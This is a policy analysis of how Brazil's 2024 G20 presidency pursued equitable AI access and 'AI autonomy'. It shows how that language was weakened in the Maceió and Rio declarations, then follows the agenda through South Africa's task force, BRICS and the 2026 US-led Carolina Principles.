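| Help for poorer countries | "equitable access to critical AI resources like datasets and computing power" | "enhance AI-related resources" |
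| Third aim | "digital and AI autonomy" | "digital and AI empowerment" |
| National rules | Should let nations "independently manage their digital and AI infrastructures" | Should be "agile innovation-friendly and forward-looking" |
| Research and patents | "An important concentration emerges" | Countries differ in their capacity for innovation |

The biggest change is to the description of the problem. The toolkit describes some countries as lacking resources while a few companies and countries hold most of them. Annex 4 keeps the point about shortage but omits the one about concentration. This affects what a reader would expect governments to do. A shortage suggests training and investment, which don't require anyone to give anything up, whereas concentration suggests competition policy or sharing.

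Brazil had applied the idea of equitable access to datasets and computing power, which are needed to make AI. Annex 4 also changes this, applying the idea to AI's benefits, which a country can enjoy as a customer. Paragraph 21 of the declaration's main text still mentions computing power, but not equitable access to it.

"Empowerment" is vaguer than "autonomy", and Brazil had already used both words in the toolkit. But some of the idea of autonomy remains in Annex 4, which recommends support to improve countries' "capacity to determine their own digital and AI future". This is close to Brazil's definition of autonomy, though Brazil had claimed autonomy for every nation, while Annex 4 treats that capacity as a purpose of support for low- and middle-income countries and communities.

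The toolkit had addressed its recommendations to G20 members, but the annex attributes these milder ones to the Brazilian presidency and doesn't direct them at anyone in particular. By welcoming the annex, ministers expressed general approval without promising to carry out its recommendations.

The declaration and its annexes do not use the terms "autonomy", "sovereignty" or "Global South". The first two absences are significant because the G20 summary of the April seminar had a heading on promoting digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy in AI. The absence of "Global South" is less significant, since ministers referred many times to "developing countries", the usual diplomatic term for much the same group.

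None of this shows which members objected to which wording. Mielli named China and the United States but did not link either country to a specific phrase. Brazil may also have dropped some words before anyone asked it to, because it knew it needed every member's consent. The toolkit contained a warning that the pursuit of autonomy could fragment markets, so even a government that supported the idea might have preferred another term.

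### How participants and critics judged it

Ambassador Luciano Mazza, who chaired the working group, called the results "positive and substantial" in the G20 report from Maceió. Mielli told the Associated Press that there was a consensus that the world's richest countries should collaborate to reduce the global asymmetry in AI development, but the ministers called only for cooperation in general and gave rich countries no special duty.

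Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, saw the declaration as an important step towards a global understanding on AI regulation. According to heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*, the German government also supported Brazil's initiative to promote the use of AI in the Global South. The initiative therefore had public support from a rich member, but it concerned the use of AI, which was always the less contentious part of Brazil's theme.

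UNESCO (2024) praised "significant progress" on information integrity and ethical AI governance. As Brazil's knowledge partner, UNESCO had helped write the papers, so it was partly judging its own work. Although ministers reaffirmed only the UNESCO Recommendation, UNESCO presented them as having also reaffirmed the Recommendation's methods, including the readiness assessment on which Brazil based the toolkit.

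*Transformação Digital Inclusiva*, by Bioni and colleagues, is more measured. It says that the engagement groups went further than the governments, and that the São Luís Declaration's approach to data justice and overlapping forms of discrimination influenced the official texts "to some extent". The call for representative datasets supports that. Ministers did not take up the groups' more expensive proposals, such as development aid to help poorer countries participate.

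The AI chapter's most serious weakness is that it contains no sum of money, no deadline and no means of checking progress. Ministers were more specific about internet access in the same declaration, where they reaffirmed a target of halving the digital gender divide by 2030, welcomed a set of indicators for measuring connectivity, and discussed the role of development banks and other sources of finance. They could have tracked AI in a similar way, using the figures on data centres, supercomputers and patents already in Brazil's toolkit.

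Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) called the G20's digital agenda "vague and non-committal". The think tank was responding to the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), from the following year's ministerial meeting in Cape Town. The think tank's complaint about commitments also applies to the AI chapter of the Maceió declaration. It also regretted a lack of consensus on underlying principles, but ministers in Maceió had at least agreed on some.

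Defenders of the G20 would say that critics expect the wrong thing from it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The artificial intelligence race and the first international treaty on AI* (2024) suggests that a binding global agreement may be too ambitious for the group. Data Privacy Brasil's *Agenda-setting and networked influence in digital policy* argues that the presidency was valuable partly because it changed the terms of debate, even through proposals that governments did not adopt. The organisation has an interest in this view, since Bioni, one of its founders, helped lead the T20's work. But the view matches the Brazilian government's reason for negotiating over wording, which was that language agreed in the G20 has a better chance of being accepted in other forums.

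That argument is good for the passages on languages, datasets and participation in AI development, which diplomats can quote elsewhere. It is weaker for compute, because quoting the text in other forums does not fund computers, and even a non-binding text can include a voluntary fund, a target or a yearly report.

The UNESCO assessments provide some follow-up outside the G20. In September 2024 UNESCO counted more than 60 countries using its readiness method, including India, Indonesia and Brazil, and said that Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had finished their assessments. A government can use an assessment to learn what it lacks, but in the declaration ministers did not ask anyone to report the results back to them. Mielli hoped that leaders would refer to the AI work in their own declaration in November and that South Africa would continue that work.

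## AI in the Rio Leaders' Declaration and what followed

At their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November 2024, the G20 leaders adopted a declaration of 85 paragraphs (G20, 2024). Paragraphs 77 to 79 form a section on AI in the chapter on reforming global governance, after passages on the UN Security Council, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization. The declaration covers internet access and digital government much earlier, in the chapter on social inclusion and the fight against hunger and poverty.

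This placement suits Brazil's argument that developing countries should help write the rules for AI. It offers less support for the argument that they should be able to build AI, since that takes computers and data as well as a say in the rules.

### What came from New Delhi

The leaders took much of paragraph 77 from the 2023 New Delhi declaration. They reused the opening sentence of India's paragraph on AI, about the prosperity AI could bring, and nearly all of its list of issues to address. The phrase "for good and for all" comes from that paragraph's heading. The "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" was also in the New Delhi declaration, so it is not evidence that Brazil gave way to the United States or to technology companies in 2024.

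Leaders adjusted that promise in Rio. In New Delhi they said they "will pursue" a pro-innovation approach that takes AI's risks into account. In Rio they said they "will seek to promote" one that "will limit risks", which is a weaker commitment to a slightly stronger aim.

Most of the new material in paragraph 77 concerns developing countries and the UN:

- Discussions on international AI governance need to include the voices of developed and developing countries.
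- The UN has a role in promoting cooperation on AI, "alongside other existing fora".
- Digital divides are growing within and between countries, and developing countries need help to build capacity.
- Leaders reaffirmed the UNESCO Recommendation together with the G20 AI Principles.

These points match Brazil's aims but are cautious. Leaders recognised a role for the UN but did not give it the lead, which leaves room for the OECD and the G7. They called for capacity building without saying who should pay for it. The sentence about voices gives no country a vote or a seat. Leaders could be specific about representation when an institution already existed. In the same chapter, they welcomed a 25th chair on the IMF's executive board to strengthen Sub-Saharan Africa's representation.

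### What leaders left out of the Maceió text

The ministers' declaration two months earlier had gone further on what countries need to build AI. The table compares the AI passages of the three declarations.

| Subject | New Delhi leaders, 2023 | Maceió ministers, 2024 | Rio leaders, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Pro-innovation | Risk-based and innovation-friendly | Pro-innovation, limiting risks |
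| Computing power | Not mentioned | A means of developing expertise | Not mentioned |
| Open source | Not mentioned | A means of developing expertise | Not mentioned |
| Training data | Bias listed as an issue | Varied and representative datasets | Bias listed as an issue |
| Developing countries | Not mentioned | Should take part in developing, deploying and using AI | Should have a voice in governance and help with capacity |
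| UNESCO Recommendation | Not mentioned | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed |

Leaders kept Brazil's points about participation and left out the ones about resources. Lack of space may explain part of this, since ministers had seven paragraphs for AI. But leaders found room in paragraph 78 to promote AI for education, health and women's empowerment. They probably found it easier to reuse sentences they had agreed on in New Delhi than to reopen a dispute about computing power.

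The loss of "risk-based" also matters because the term describes a method of regulation, whereas "limit risks" describes only a goal. No government had to change its laws as a result, but supporters of risk-based rules could no longer quote the leaders in support of their position.

Some of the ideas missing from the AI section appear elsewhere in the declaration in general terms. In paragraph 30, on research, leaders favoured open science and voluntary technology transfer, and acknowledged the need to reduce inequalities in "the access and production of science, technology, and innovation". This language could also cover AI. The ministers addressed computing power, but the leaders did not, and their AI section does not mention the Maceió declaration or Brazil's toolkit.

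### Little on the safety of advanced AI

Leaders replaced the New Delhi declaration's "responsible" AI with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, using the same adjectives as the title of the US-led UN resolution. They also listed safety and "appropriate human oversight" among the issues that governments must address.

The Rio Leaders' Declaration does not ask companies to test powerful models before release or report serious incidents. It also does not discuss the use of AI in cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. It mentions generative AI once, as a source of opportunities and challenges.

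Most G20 members, including Brazil, China and the United States, had already acknowledged these concerns in November 2023, when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Members may have preferred to leave the subject to the series of summits that began there. But Russia, Mexico and South Africa had not signed the declaration, and the G20 could have brought them into the discussion.

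### Copyright, platforms and Argentina's objections

Leaders also addressed AI in two paragraphs of the chapter on social inclusion. In paragraph 28, on culture, they called for stronger global engagement in discussions about copyright online and "the impacts of AI on copyright right holders". They did not say whether a company needs permission, or has to pay, to train a model on someone's songs or novels.

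The leaders said in paragraph 29 that new technologies such as AI had dramatically affected the speed, scale and reach of disinformation, hate speech and other online harms. They emphasised that platforms should be transparent and responsible, and promised to work with them. The paragraph kept the main achievement of the ministers' chapter on information integrity. Ministers had wanted AI in information ecosystems to be auditable, but the leaders dropped that requirement and said only that transparency and explainability "can be key" to healthy information ecosystems.

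Argentina let the declaration pass, but President Javier Milei's office announced that he did not support several points, including what it called limits on free speech on social media and the infringement of sovereignty by institutions of global governance. The office did not mention AI. Its complaint about speech presumably refers to paragraph 29, although in that paragraph the leaders asked platforms for transparency and did not ask them to remove posts.

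### AI at work

Paragraph 78 is mostly about workers. Leaders acknowledged that AI can create opportunities but also poses risks to workers' rights and well-being. They encouraged companies to consult workers when introducing digital technologies, through "social dialogue" (talks between employers, workers and sometimes governments) or in other ways. They reasoned that new technology works best when companies take account of what workers observe.

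This is closer to the unions' position than most of the AI section, but weaker than the São Luís Declaration's demand for collective bargaining over AI. In paragraph 31, the leaders reaffirmed their commitment to collective bargaining but did not link it to AI.

They also welcomed a decision by the G20's labour ministers to establish guidelines for "safe, secure and trustworthy" use of AI at work. This gave the ministers a specific document to produce, but the leaders assigned no similar task for computing power or datasets. The leaders also set no deadline for the guidelines and did not say what they should require of employers.

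### How much the leaders promised

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto identifies the commitments in each summit declaration. Its paper *The 2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2024) counts 174. Eight, or 5%, were on digitisation, compared with 28 on climate change and 25 on development. AI had no category of its own.

Three of the eight come from earlier in the declaration: using digital technology to reduce inequalities, working with platforms, and bridging digital divides. So at most five can come from the AI section.

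The method counts even broad statements as commitments. In the first of the 174, leaders reaffirm their commitment to "a just world and a sustainable planet". The count gives equal weight to a promise with a deadline and a promise to continue discussions, and it does not measure a subject's importance, since trade accounts for only one commitment. But it shows that AI was a small part of what leaders agreed to do in Rio.

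### South Africa's task force

In paragraph 79, leaders looked forward, under South Africa's presidency, to further work by the Digital Economy Working Group and discussions in a "High-Level Initiative/Task-Force" on AI and innovation. South Africa delivered both, adding data governance and sustainable development to the task force's name. Both bodies met at ministerial level in Cape Town at the end of September 2025.

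South Africa had hoped for agreed texts, but both meetings ended with only a chair's statement. Mondli Gungubele, a South African deputy minister, had told an earlier meeting of the task force that the voice of the Global South should be "embedded in every line" of the final ministerial declaration.

Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) blames "key G20 Member States" for not supporting the agenda, without naming them. The think tank was a knowledge partner to the presidency, so it had both a close view of the process and a stake in it. South Africa had widened the subject to the whole AI supply chain, including mining, data labelling, content moderation, and the energy and water that data centres use. The wider scope added issues that Brazil's studies had largely left out, but also gave members more to disagree about.

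The working group's statement restored much of what leaders had omitted in Rio. The G20 chair said that the meeting was building on the Maceió declaration, and recorded support for risk-based policy, representative datasets, open-source AI and cooperation on "the deployment of computing facilities". The statement also called for auditing tools for AI systems in general, an idea that ministers in Maceió had applied only to online information. The published version still contains a bracketed comment from the European Union about mismatched annexes, which suggests that members had negotiated the text before it became the chair's statement.

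The G20's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development* (2025), the statement issued the following day, produced more practical results. The African Union and South Africa had developed an AI for Africa Initiative, through which G20 members can choose to work with African countries on computing power, training, datasets and infrastructure. UNESCO set up a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI policies.

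The chair also recorded support for "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", whereas ministers in Maceió had avoided the words "autonomy" and "sovereignty". An annex encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI development in places where they "extract data value", which addresses the complaint about data exports raised at Brazil's 2024 seminar.

### The Johannesburg summit

G20 leaders met in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025 for the group's first summit in Africa. According to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*, their AI text recalled the New Delhi and Rio declarations and repeated the list of issues, from human rights to data governance. Leaders noted UNESCO's facility and welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative, including its aims of promoting access to computing power and supporting sovereign AI capabilities.

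A year after Rio, a leaders' declaration included the part of Brazil's agenda that concerned resources, at least for Africa. But it made contributions of money and technology voluntary. The United States, the member best able to share computing power, boycotted the summit, and Argentina attended but did not endorse the declaration.

### Brazil's BRICS presidency

Brazil chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025. That July, the group's leaders met in Rio de Janeiro and adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They put the UN at the centre of AI governance and defended digital sovereignty, meaning each country's right to make its own rules and develop its own technology. Their position was much closer to the idea of AI autonomy in Brazil's toolkit than anything the G20 had adopted in 2024.

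The ideas then returned to the G20 through South Africa, which also belongs to BRICS. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Cape Town task force that its work had "echoed" the BRICS statement.

BRICS could agree on stronger language because the United States, the European Union and Japan are not members, but their absence also limits what the statement can achieve. China is the only BRICS country with an AI industry close in size to America's. A poorer country that wants access to chips or models through the group therefore depends largely on China, which may still be a useful alternative to American suppliers.

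### The American presidency

The United States took over the presidency in December 2025 and did not invite South Africa to its meetings. Ministers held their main discussion of AI on 1 and 2 September 2026 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would urge members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Canada indicated that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

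G20 ministers reached consensus, which the digital ministers had not done under South Africa's presidency. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 countries had agreed. *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) lists Brazil among the participants, but not South Africa.

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) mainly says that governments should apply each sector's existing rules where they can and write new ones only to fill gaps. A medical AI system, for example, would mainly fall under medical regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, cited drone deliveries as a case that did need new rules, because aviation law was not written with them in mind. The United States had also asked for a pledge against new oversight bodies,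 but ministers did not adopt one.

In their main statement, the G20 ministers treated Brazil's themes very differently from the leaders in Rio:

- **Earlier agreements:** They acknowledged the G20 AI Principles, where leaders in Rio had reaffirmed them. They mentioned neither the UNESCO Recommendation nor the UN.
- **Inequality:** They wanted AI to benefit "all our peoples" but did not discuss divides between countries. Their one reference to "developing countries" is about helping them develop and administer intellectual property rules.
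- **Computing power:** They listed it among the conditions for using AI in their own public services.
- **Technology transfer:** They wanted to address compulsory transfer as a barrier to market access.
- **Work:** They emphasised training and voluntary partnerships with companies, and left out the social dialogue that leaders had encouraged in Rio.

The ministers did, however, call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". This supports Brazil's autonomy to set its own AI rules and also protects the United States from international regulation. The ministers also supported domestic technological capabilities for building AI, but offered only voluntary cooperation to countries that lack them.

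China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting AI standards and described open source as an effective way to close the digital divide, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The ministers' texts included neither open source nor a role for the UN. Jiang also met the head of Brazil's delegation.

The Digital Economy Working Group, which had led the G20's work on AI under Brazil, is also absent from both Chapel Hill documents. Kratsios said a G20 Innovation Working Group had finalised the Carolina Principles within a few months (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*).

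Some of the attention to AI's risks has moved to the finance ministers, who met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. They supported investment in AI and computing while stressing the need to manage financial risks, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*. Stan reported that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned them that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. This warning about advanced AI is more specific than anything in the Rio declaration.

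Leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reported that local experts expected AI and Latin America to be major topics. In July, however, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) had cited sources who said that Washington had stripped much of the substance from the G20's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for talks between the American and Chinese presidents.
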